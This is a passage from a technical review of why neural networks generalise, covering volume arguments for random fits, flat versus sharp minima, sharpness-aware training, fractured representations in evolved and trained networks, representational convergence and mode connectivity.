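
### Theory about random fits

Madhow and Wang proved in *Deep lifts* (October 2026) that a random fit can generalise well when a much smaller network could do the same job. Their proof, for ReLU networks with continuous weights, compares the volume of good fits with the volume of bad ones.

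Suppose a network 5 units wide computes the target function, and the network in use is 100 units wide. In each layer of the large network, five units can copy the small one while strongly negative biases keep the other 95 switched off. The weights leading out of those 95 units multiply zeros, so 9,500 of the 10,000 weights between two hidden layers can take any value. Only the other 500 have to stay within narrow ranges. An enormous number of weight settings therefore make the large network compute nearly the same function as the small one.

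The copies of the small network fit every correctly labelled example, so their volume doesn't shrink as data are added. Bad fits become rarer, because a network that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a chance of 0.9^1,000, or less than one in 10^45, of fitting 1,000 independent examples. With enough data, the copies must take up more volume than all the bad fits combined.

For a small network of width w and depth d inside a large one of width W and depth D, Madhow and Wang's bound on the error rate with n examples is proportional to wdWD/n, apart from logarithmic factors. An error here means missing the target by more than a chosen tolerance. The bound requires that:

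- the small network computes the target to within half the tolerance;
- every weight lies between −M and M, for some M of at least 1;
- the large network is wider than the small one and at least as deep;
- the labels are correct.

With w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 10, the expression is 10,000/n. So even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is uninformative until there are more than 10,000 examples. That is fewer than the network's roughly 90,000 weights, but far more than in any of the guess-and-check experiments.

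Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels, if the network has enough extra width to memorise them and M is large enough. When a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at around Wε. For a network 100 units wide with 1% of its labels wrong, that is about 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. They describe choosing uniformly among perfect fits as an unrealistic way to learn, but study it to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser.

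Theory also supports the view that the training method explains good results. In a 2025 study that Pakman and colleagues cite, Alexander and others analysed guess and check for matrix factorisation, in which the model is a product of weight matrices, with or without non-linear steps between them. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and that gradient descent does better in such a case. They also proved that guess and check improves with more matrices.

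A rough argument makes both results plausible. Each entry in the product of two random matrices is a sum of many random terms, one for each unit of width. As the width grows, the entries become almost independent, so knowing some of them barely helps predict the rest. A product of many matrices stretches some directions much more than others, so its entries follow a simpler pattern that can be inferred from a few of them.

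This does not contradict Madhow and Wang. They prove that random fits eventually generalise given enough data, but not that random fits do as well as gradient descent on the same data. Their guarantee also weakens as the large network gets wider.

The experiments and proofs disagree about how the size of the network affects random fits:

| Study | Setting | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
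|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Spiral, 40 examples | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Pairs of image classes, up to 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten image classes, binary weights, up to 600 examples | Slightly better in five of six cases | Better in three cases, worse in three |
| Alexander and others | Matrix factorisation, theory | Worse | Better |

Pakman and colleagues think these differences come from the particular networks and data sets. They may be right, but then results from one kind of network are a poor guide to results from another.

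### What the architecture favours

Volume in parameter space depends on how weights turn into functions, and therefore on the network's design. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Neural Redshift* using untrained networks. They drew random weights, computed the network's output on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern. Their measures included how quickly the output varied across the grid and how much a compression program could shorten it.

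Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. Networks with other activation functions, such as tanh or sine, computed much more complex functions as depth or weight size increased. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal values together, as the attention layers of transformers do, increased complexity, while width had no effect.

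Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward simple functions. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could still train it, but it was practically useless on new data. This is good evidence that gradient descent cannot bias every architecture toward simple functions. A network's complexity before training also correlated strongly with its complexity afterwards.

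A bias towards simple functions helps only when the target is simple. Networks biased towards complex functions could do better on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where neighbouring inputs have very different answers. Whether good solutions fill most of the volume therefore depends on both the network and the task, and people have gradually settled on networks that suit common tasks.

Pakman and colleagues regard volume as a consequence of this preference. They point out that whether a solution generalises depends on the test data as well as the training set, so the large volume of good solutions explains little by itself. They also summarise an argument linking simplicity to guess and check. Suppose random weights compute the target function with probability one in a million. Guess and check will try about a million networks before finding it, so in effect it chooses from about a million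 candidates. By a standard result, about 170 examples are enough to give 95% confidence that the chosen network's error rate is below 10%, regardless of how many weights it has.

The training method still makes a difference within one architecture, as Yu and Morozov found when they compared SGD with L-BFGS.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Comparing the test accuracy of random and trained fits cannot fully settle the question, because two groups of networks can have the same accuracy and still compute different functions. Scherlis and Belrose propose a more direct measurement. For a given trained behaviour, researchers would estimate the share of starting weights from which training leads to it, which is almost exactly the probability that training produces that behaviour. Dividing this share by the probability of drawing the behaviour at random would show how much training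 had favoured it.

A convincing test would make this measurement for many good and bad solutions of one ordinary network with continuous weights, using the network's usual starting distribution to define volume and several well-tuned optimisers to train it. It would also vary the amount of data and the width separately, with everything else held fixed, because the existing studies changed several of these at once. If volume is the main explanation, training should reach each solution about as often as its volume predicts, and changing the optimiser should matter little. If the training method is the main explanation, training should reach good solutions far more often than their volume predicts.

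Nobody has done this, and it would be difficult. Pakman and colleagues needed weeks of computing for some of their networks, even though they used at most 600 examples and weights that could take only two values. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that researchers might be able to estimate the share of starting weights from how small changes to those weights alter the end point of training. Even a result for a network with a few thousand weights would be useful, because researchers could compare it with a slower but more reliable count of the same volumes.

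## Whether flatness can tell a good minimum from a bad one

Measuring how often training reaches each solution takes a lot of compute, and a developer with a few trained networks may only want to know which one to trust. The flatness of the loss around each network may help. Developers can measure flatness from the training data alone, so if it reliably indicated quality, they could use it to identify bad minima before anyone used the networks. The evidence is mixed. Huang and colleagues' poisoned minima lay in narrow basins, and the high-loss minimum that Goldblum and colleagues built was extremely sharp. However, some bad minima are very flat, and the same network can look flat or sharp depending on how its weights are scaled.

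### Two measures of sharpness

The slope is zero at a minimum, so moving the weights a short distance r in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about λr²/2. Researchers mostly summarise the curvature in one of two ways:

- The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian gives the curvature in the steepest direction, and so the worst that a small change can do.
- The average rise in loss under random changes to all the weights depends on every direction. If the changes are independent with standard deviation ρ, the rise is about ρ²/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues.

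Sharpness measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian can disagree with sharpness measured by the average rise in loss under small random changes to the parameters. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, and one minimum has a single eigenvalue of 100 and 999 of zero, while another has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1. The first is 100 times sharper by the largest eigenvalue, but the second is 10 times sharper under random changes.

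### Why flat minima might generalise better

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) argued that a flat minimum takes less information to describe than a sharp one. Suppose a weight lies somewhere between −1 and 1. If any value within 0.125 of the best one will do, specifying the weight takes about 3 bits, because halving the range three times leaves an interval 0.25 wide. If the value has to be within 0.001, it takes about 10 bits. According to the minimum description length principle, a network that takes fewer bits to describe is simpler and should overfit less.

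They turned this argument into a training method that lowers the error and the number of bits together. On a noisy two-class task where the best possible error rate was 9.27%, ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that. Ten networks trained with the new method were at most 0.25 points above it. The method also switched off all but one hidden unit, so the improvement may have come as much from the smaller network as from flatness.

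Huang and colleagues give a more visual argument. A small change to a classifier's weights moves its decision boundary slightly, which causes no errors if the training points are far from the boundary. If the nearest training points on a line are at −1 and 1, a boundary at 0 can move by almost 1 in either direction without causing an error, but a boundary at 0.9 can move only 0.1 to the right. In their poisoned swiss-roll network, many training points were on small islands of the correct class, so slight changes to the weights misclassified them. In simplified networks, *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) showed that wide flat regions form around solutions with large margins.

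PAC-Bayes bounds also provide mathematical guarantees for networks with random noise in their weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that these bounds are tighter for flat minima because their loss stays low under more noise. But *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) points out that a bound covering every minimum below some level of sharpness guarantees nothing if that level is too high.

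### Small and large batches

Interest in flatness revived when *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) used it to explain why networks trained with large batches, which make it easier to spread training over many machines, often did worse on new data. The researchers trained six networks with batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set until the loss stopped improving. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss they could find when each weight w could move by up to 0.001(|w| + 1), expressed as a percentage of 1 plus the loss.

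| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
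| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches led to sharper minima and lower test accuracy in every case. Keskar and colleagues think this is because the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of narrow basins.

The table is weaker evidence that sharpness caused the harm. The MNIST network became about 167 times sharper but lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network became about 9 times sharper and lost 3.1 points. Remedies such as data augmentation narrowed the accuracy gap but left relatively sharp minima. Large batches also mean fewer updates per epoch. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later work that attributed the accuracy gap to this and closed it by adjusting the number of updates. Batch size may therefore have affected sharpness and accuracy separately.

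### One function, two sharpnesses

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, that a network can become sharper without any change in what it computes. The two-weight linear network with loss (1 − vw)² shows this. At its minima, where vw = 1, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and 2(v² + w²). With (v, w) set to (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), the network returns its input unchanged, so both settings would do equally well on any test, but their largest eigenvalues are 4 and about 200. Adding 0.01 to w raises the loss to 0.0001 at the first setting and to 0.01 at the second.

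Rescaling two neighbouring layers of a ReLU network in opposite directions has a similar effect. Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with some curvature, another minimum computes the same function and is as sharp as one likes. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region doesn't solve the problem, because that volume is infinite for every such minimum. In the example, the loss is below 0.01 wherever vw is between 0.9 and 1.1. This band gets narrower as v grows, but its total area is infinite.

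The objection proves that sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalises, but sharpness may still be useful for comparing networks that people actually train, because training may rarely produce such lopsided weights. In the example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − w² constant, so a run that starts with small weights ends near (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Reaching (10, 0.1) would require starting with v at about 10 or more. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) also notes that rescaling distorts gradients in the same way, and gradients are clearly useful.

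Sharpness also depends on the learning rate. Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum where the curvature in some direction is more than 2 divided by the learning rate, because each step in that direction overshoots by more than the last. It could settle at (1, 1) with any learning rate below 0.5, but at (10, 0.1) only with one below about 0.01. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, training on the full data set tends to raise sharpness to this limit, while the noise in small batches usually keeps it lower. A network's sharpness may therefore reflect its training settings more than its quality.

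### Measures that allow for rescaling

Researchers have since developed measures that don't change under rescaling. The best known is adaptive sharpness, which changes each weight in proportion to its size. Raising both weights by 1% raises vw by about 2% at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the two settings get the same score. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures a change to the weights by its effect on the network's predictions.

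Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. Suppose a binary classifier gives the correct label a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability p of about 0.88. The curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the score is p(1 − p), or about 0.105. Tripling the output weights raises the score to 6 and lowers the curvature to about 0.0025, but doesn't change any classification. Proportional changes to the weights now move the score three times as far, which alone would multiply their second-order effect on the loss by nine. But the curvature has fallen by a factor of more than 40, so the network looks flatter only because it is more confident.

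### Comparisons across many networks

For *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They varied seven settings, such as depth, batch size and weight decay, and tested how well about 40 measures predicted the gap between training and test accuracy. Measures based on sharpness, including some from PAC-Bayes bounds, did best overall. The researchers warned that a measure could correlate with the gap only because a setting affected both.

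*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that good averages can hide complete failures. They tested 24 measures on pairs of networks that differed in width, depth, learning rate or amount of data. For every measure, there was at least one kind of difference where it was always wrong about which network generalized better. Judging measures by their worst case is harsh, because one narrow failure is enough to reject a measure. But someone inspecting a single new network usually can't tell whether it is one of the cases where the measure fails.

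The results were worse for newer networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) compared adaptive sharpness with test error, with and without a correction for confidence. A positive correlation means that flatter networks made fewer errors.

| Networks | Relation between sharpness and error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Close to zero or negative |
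| 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, mostly fine-tuned on ImageNet | Weak on ImageNet, negative on three shifted test sets |
| 50 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models | No correlation above 0.04 |
| ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 | Strong among networks with the same data augmentation, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | No strong positive correlation, and −0.68 without the correction |

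The learning rate explains some of this. Networks trained with higher learning rates tended to be flatter. A high rate often helps when training from scratch, but in fine-tuning it can destroy features that CLIP learned from its much larger original data set, so the flatter networks did worse on unfamiliar kinds of images.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also showed that the right measure depends on the task. They studied linear models in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable rescaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. Suppose the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both fit the data. The first solution is flatter on average (1 against 2), and the second is flatter in the worst case (0.5 against 1). The first is a better guess if the true rule uses few inputs,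 and the second is better if it uses many, but we can't tell from the training loss how many it uses.

Comparisons between data sets are also unreliable. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) found that a well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same values for ResNet-50 networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although their test errors were very different.

The success of training methods designed to find flat minima is better evidence for the idea. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes a small step uphill, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This roughly minimises the highest loss within a fixed distance of the weights, but each step takes about twice as much computation. SAM often improves test accuracy, though perhaps partly for reasons other than flatness, and some of the CIFAR-10 networks in the table were trained with it.

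### Flat minima from too little data

Most experiments on flatness compare networks trained on the same data in different ways. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, varied the amount of data instead:

1. They trained networks on sets of different sizes, from 60 to 60,000 images for MNIST and from 50 to 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The larger sets included the smaller ones.
2. They measured every network's loss on one of the smaller sets, which networks trained on more data also fitted.
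3. They moved each network's weights in 500 random directions, recorded the distance at which the loss passed 0.1, and combined the distances into a volume as Huang and colleagues had done.

The main networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units for MNIST and 512 and 256 for CIFAR-10. The researchers used AdamW, averaged results over ten random seeds, and scaled the random directions to the size of the weights to account for weight rescaling.

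The networks trained on the least data had the largest basins and generalised worst. Networks trained on 60 MNIST images reached 67.5% test accuracy, compared with 97.7% for networks trained on all 60,000. When basins were measured on those same 60 images, the more accurate networks had much smaller ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 19.7% with 50 training images and 52.8% with all of them, and the more accurate networks again had smaller basins.

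Volume estimates depend heavily on the few longest distances, but on MNIST the average and shortest distances mostly gave the same ranking. The pattern also held for convolutional networks, for SGD and SAM, and with a loss threshold of 0.01. It is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one measurement.

A likely reason is that a network trained on 60 images only has to keep its decision boundaries away from those 60. A network trained on 60,000 has to fit its boundaries between many more images, which leaves less room for the weights to move. If the first network is also more confident about its images, that may contribute, because scaling the directions doesn't correct for confidence.

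The flat solutions disappear as data are added because their loss on the new images is too high. In the image tasks, networks trained on a given set had larger basins on that set than networks trained on more data, but these larger basins still shrank as the set grew. With D training examples, the longest distance fell roughly as D^−0.18 for MNIST and D^−0.34 for CIFAR-10, so a thousand times more data shortened it by factors of about 3.6 and 10. The exponents vary with the loss threshold.

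Fan and colleagues also repeated the poisoning experiments on 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Poisoned minima usually had smaller basins than ordinary ones, even when the wrongly labelled examples added only about 3% to the original data, though some lightly poisoned CIFAR-10 runs were exceptions. Bad minima can therefore be sharper than good ones when they come from wrong labels and flatter when they come from too little data.

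The swiss roll and arithmetic modulo 97 were partial exceptions to the results on data size. Among the larger training sets, adding data sometimes led to larger minima, so the better solutions were also flatter. These differences were about as large as those between random seeds, and on the swiss roll the choice of loss threshold could change which minimum looked larger. The researchers suggest that training could still favour small basins if there are enough of them, but they did not count the basins.

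A network trained on modular arithmetic provided another counterexample during grokking. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose dramatically, but the basin shrank steadily. Choosing the flattest checkpoint would therefore have selected a network that had memorised its data. The final network probably follows a simple rule that needs precise weights. If so, flatness is a poor guide to the simplicity that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cared about.

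Flatness was more useful when Fan and colleagues kept the data fixed. SAM found larger basins than AdamW and modestly improved accuracy. Small batches also produced larger basins and better accuracy. Among networks that differed only in their random seed, the relation between basin size and accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data.

### Forgetting in language models

The case for flatness is stronger when the other measure tests how well the model tolerates changes to its weights. Fine-tuning a language model often makes it forget some of what it learned in pretraining. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, can also damage the model. Both move the weights away from the pretrained solution, so by the λr²/2 formula, they should do less harm when the curvature is low in the direction the weights move.

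Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* by pretraining models of 20 to 150 million parameters with AdamW or SAM and fine-tuning them on five data sets. The SAM models had a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss but forgot less. When the researchers fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models to the same loss on computer code, the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. The SAM models also forgot less when compared with AdamW models of equal pretraining loss, so SAM's advantage was not just the effect of stopping pretraining early.

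They then turned to OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more with either its usual method or SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower on benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2. But it lost 31% less performance than the other version after fine-tuning on one mathematics data set, 22% less on another and 35% less on instruction following. It also lost 40% less when quantised to 4 bits. SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on music data, and the researchers could not explain why.

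Watts and colleagues also found that, in the 60-million-parameter models, curvature in the direction that fine-tuning took was lower after SAM. The formula usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, especially for large changes, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, and even the largest model was small by current standards.

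### When flatness is informative

Flatness is most informative about how a network will respond to changes in its weights. It can also help compare networks that share an architecture and a training set but differ in batch size or optimiser, although held-out data usually give a more direct comparison. A flatness measurement is only weak evidence of whether a minimum is good or bad, because it depends on the learning rate, the network's confidence and the amount of data.

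Flatness is a poor guide when held-out data can't separate the candidates, which is when a sign of quality would be most useful. In the two-feature example, the Hessian of the training loss (1 − w₁ − w₂)² has eigenvalues of 4 and 0 at every minimum. The solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are therefore equally flat, but only (1, 0) keeps working when the second feature turns into noise. Adaptive sharpness can't separate them either, because swapping the two weights doesn't change the training loss. The BERT models had the same problem in practice, since their sharpness gave almost no indication of which ones would do well on HANS.

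## Whether networks with equal scores work the same way inside

In the two-feature example, the right test could distinguish the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but no test of outputs can distinguish two networks that agree on every possible input. Some researchers think one of these networks can still be a worse solution, because how a network computes its answers affects what it can learn next.

Suppose the target is 2|x|. One network computes |x| and multiplies it by a single weight, a = 2. Another uses a separate weight for each side, computing a₁ReLU(x) + a₂ReLU(−x) with both weights equal to 2. Their outputs are identical everywhere. Then suppose the target changes to 3|x|, but all the new training examples have positive x. Training moves a to 3, which corrects both sides of the first network. In the second network, training moves a₁ to 3, but a₂ stays at 2 because it has no effect on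 the new examples, so the network is wrong for every negative x. If the target had changed only for positive x, the second network would have been the better one.

### Evolved and trained pictures

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Stanley, Lehman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that training towards a fixed objective, usually with SGD, tends to produce fractured and entangled representations even when the network's outputs are right. A representation is the pattern of activity inside a network. It is fractured if the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if parts that should be independent affect each other.

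Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and output the pixel's colour. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered and combined the parents' networks to make the next 15. The networks started small and gained units and connections over the generations. Users had no set target and could continue from each other's pictures.

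These networks are unusually easy to inspect, because one picture shows a network's output for every possible pixel. The activity of each hidden unit also forms a picture. Kumar and colleagues made the comparison as follows:

1. They took the evolved networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote each as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation.
2. They gave copies of these layered networks random weights and trained them for 100,000 steps to reproduce the pictures.
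3. They compared the hidden units of the evolved and trained networks, then varied single weights and watched how the pictures changed.

The trained network's skull image looks the same as the evolved network's. Inside the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides match only at the output, after 12 layers of mostly irregular patterns. Changing the weights also has very different effects in the two networks.

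| Picture | Changing one weight of the evolved network | Changing one weight of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | Can open the mouth or close one eye, and leaves a recognisable skull | Distorts the skull and nearly always breaks its symmetry |
| Butterfly | Gives recognisable variations with matching wings | Often breaks the symmetry of the wings |
| Apple | Can swing the stem without changing the rest | Often changes several parts together, such as the apple's size and its stem |

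These are selected examples, but Kumar and colleagues describe them as typical and published the full set of weight changes. They also considered whether the trained network might be well organised in a way that isn't visible in single units. Changing weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the units divide up the activity, still produced meaningless distortions. Networks that used only ReLUs also looked disorganised.

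### Why the difference might matter

Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to harm generalisation where training data are sparse, because a rule learned in one context may not apply in another. They also expect harm to creativity, because inventing a new face, for example, means changing some features while keeping others, such as symmetry. They expect further learning to suffer because training makes small changes to the weights, and most of these changes break something in a fractured network. If a model had separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, improving one would not improve the other.

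The experiment doesn't measure any of these harms directly. Gradient descent changes weights in directions that reduce the loss, so the effect of arbitrary changes is only a rough guide to how well a network will learn. A more direct test would have been to train both skull networks on a second skull and see which learned faster.

The comparison also favours the evolved networks. Picbreeder's users kept choosing pictures whose altered versions they liked, so the search selected for networks in which small changes give attractive results. The weight test measures nearly the same property. The trained network was given only one skull picture, and nothing in it indicates that a mouth can open. Every training step also used all the pixels, so training lacked the batch noise that helped networks leave bad solutions in other experiments.

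Kumar and colleagues would accept part of this, since they attribute the difference largely to the path the search took. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, long before anything like a skull, and later networks built on it. They also cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, in which evolution towards a fixed picture produced larger networks than the ones Picbreeder's users had found for the same picture. If they are right, having a fixed target may matter more than using gradient descent.

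### Orderly networks from gradient descent

Later work shows that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of the evolved networks and trained the weights from random values. With suitable settings, many hidden units became symmetric, though the result was fragile. They also started from densely connected networks and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns.

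Do and colleagues measured this by disturbing each non-zero weight in turn and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Their method scored above zero on the skull, butterfly and apple, while three standard ways of removing weights scored zero on all three pictures with the same number of weights left. The score also peaked at a particular depth for each picture. The measure is crude because a weight that does almost nothing passes the test. The optimiser Muon gave higher scores than Adam but also reached a lower training loss, so the training loss did reflect some of the difference in organisation.

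A November follow-up that also involved Stanley and Lehman, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), instead added a penalty to the training loss. A second network compresses the activity of the first network's hidden units into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, and the penalty grows with the reconstruction error. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. The best butterfly networks had more symmetric units than those trained normally, but the results varied with the random seed, and the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate.

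The penalty also seems to help learning. Adding the best version to weight decay cut the median number of steps a small transformer needed to grok division modulo 97 from 98,000 to 8,000, though each step took more computation and Sheppard and colleagues chose the settings by trial and error. In some versions, a second network with fixed random weights also sped up learning, but by less. So the benefit may come partly from restricting how the activity can vary, even if the second network hasn't learned what regular patterns look like.

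### From small pictures to large models

A large language model is trained on many examples of most concepts, which might push it towards a shared mechanism. Kumar and colleagues take this possibility seriously but point to signs of fracture in large models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but when they asked it to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time instead of 9. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence, and it could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's.

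These examples are only weak evidence, because they involve a few trials on models that are now old, and GPT-4 already got the animal question right. In the word task, GPT-4o also changed "am" to "are" or "were" when it should have left the word alone, which Kumar and colleagues take as a hint that grammar interferes with following the instruction. But a model might use one mechanism to replace both numbers and words, and still fail on words because it strongly prefers likely text. Kumar and colleagues reply that a later model could answer correctly through better coverage while staying fractured inside, as the trained skull network did. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside the models.

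Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, which tracked the board with many narrow rules instead of a few general ones. They also cite Anthropic's research in which Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using rough estimates of the two numbers. But using several rules isn't always a fault, since a person might add the same numbers by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately.

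Kumar and colleagues suggest that entanglement explains why many neurons appear to respond to unrelated concepts. More recently, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. This is evidence against severe entanglement in that model, but the model could still be fractured, because several neurons could do the same job in different contexts.

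### Evidence that networks converge

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that separately trained networks are often alike inside. One might expect them to differ a great deal if ordinary training produced arbitrary patchworks. Researchers have found similar representations in networks with different random starts, widths and architectures, in networks trained on different image collections, and even between image models and text models. The similarity tends to grow as models get larger and perform better. In a 2024 paper, Huh and others proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable models approach a shared statistical picture of the world.

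Networks may learn similar representations partly because different data sets share statistical structure. Theorists have also proved that SGD's bias makes representations converge in deep linear networks. But Simon and colleagues list how far the similarity extends as an open problem, mainly because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it. Some methods compare the similarities that two networks assign to every pair of inputs, while others check only whether the same inputs are close neighbours in both. Another method, called stitching, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tests whether the combination works.

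*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that network size alone can raise some of these scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the full patterns of similarity between inputs. If two networks' activity is independent random noise, with d units in each and n inputs, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). For 1,024 units and 1,024 inputs that is 0.5, although the networks have nothing in common. A measure based on each input's 10 nearest neighbours would give only about 0.01, however many units the networks had.

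Deeper models also have more chances of a high similarity score by luck, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling which text went with which image, recalculating the final score each time, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. More capable models therefore seem to agree more on which inputs are close neighbours, but there is much less evidence that they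 agree on the overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that their representations are good. In the first network for 2|x|, the inputs 2 and −2 produce the same hidden activity. In the second, they produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are far apart. A nearest-neighbour measure would detect this difference, but two networks of the second kind would match each other exactly. Convergence is evidence that training does not produce arbitrary patchworks, but most trained networks could still share a fault.

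### Paths between solutions

Researchers can also compare two solutions by checking whether they are mode-connected, meaning that some path between them in the loss landscape keeps the loss low all the way. They have found curved paths of this kind between many separately trained networks, and sometimes a straight line is enough. Many apparently separate minima are therefore parts of one connected low-loss region.

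Spare units help explain why. Swapping the two hidden units of −1 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) changes the weights but not the computation. Halfway along the straight line between the two settings, both units have an output weight of zero, so the network outputs −1 everywhere and its squared error on the four training points rises from 0 to 8. A third unit provides a way round:

1. While the spare unit's output weight is zero, change its input weight and bias to match the first unit's. This has no effect on the output.
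2. Move the first unit's output weight gradually to the spare unit. The two units are identical, so the output still doesn't change.
3. The first unit is now spare and can become a copy of the second in the same way. Repeat until the swap is complete.

Networks connected by a low-loss path may still use different mechanisms. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Lubana and others, which found that a straight low-loss path can indicate that two networks rely on similar parts of the input. Curved paths could connect even networks that rely on different parts. This fits an earlier finding by Juneja and others that grouping 100 BERT models by low-loss paths gave nearly the same groups as sorting them by their use of word order.

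Straight paths are not a reliable test in general, though. The swapped networks work exactly the same way but have a barrier between them. In the two-feature example, the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rely on different features, but the straight line between them has zero loss throughout.

### Moving along flat directions

Lubana and others compared already trained networks. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues instead started from one trained network and explored the low-loss region around it. They looked for directions in which the weights can move with almost no effect on the outputs. The loss has almost no curvature in these directions, which together make up the approximate null space of its Hessian. In the two-feature example, the only such direction raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, and following it leads from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) or (0, 1).

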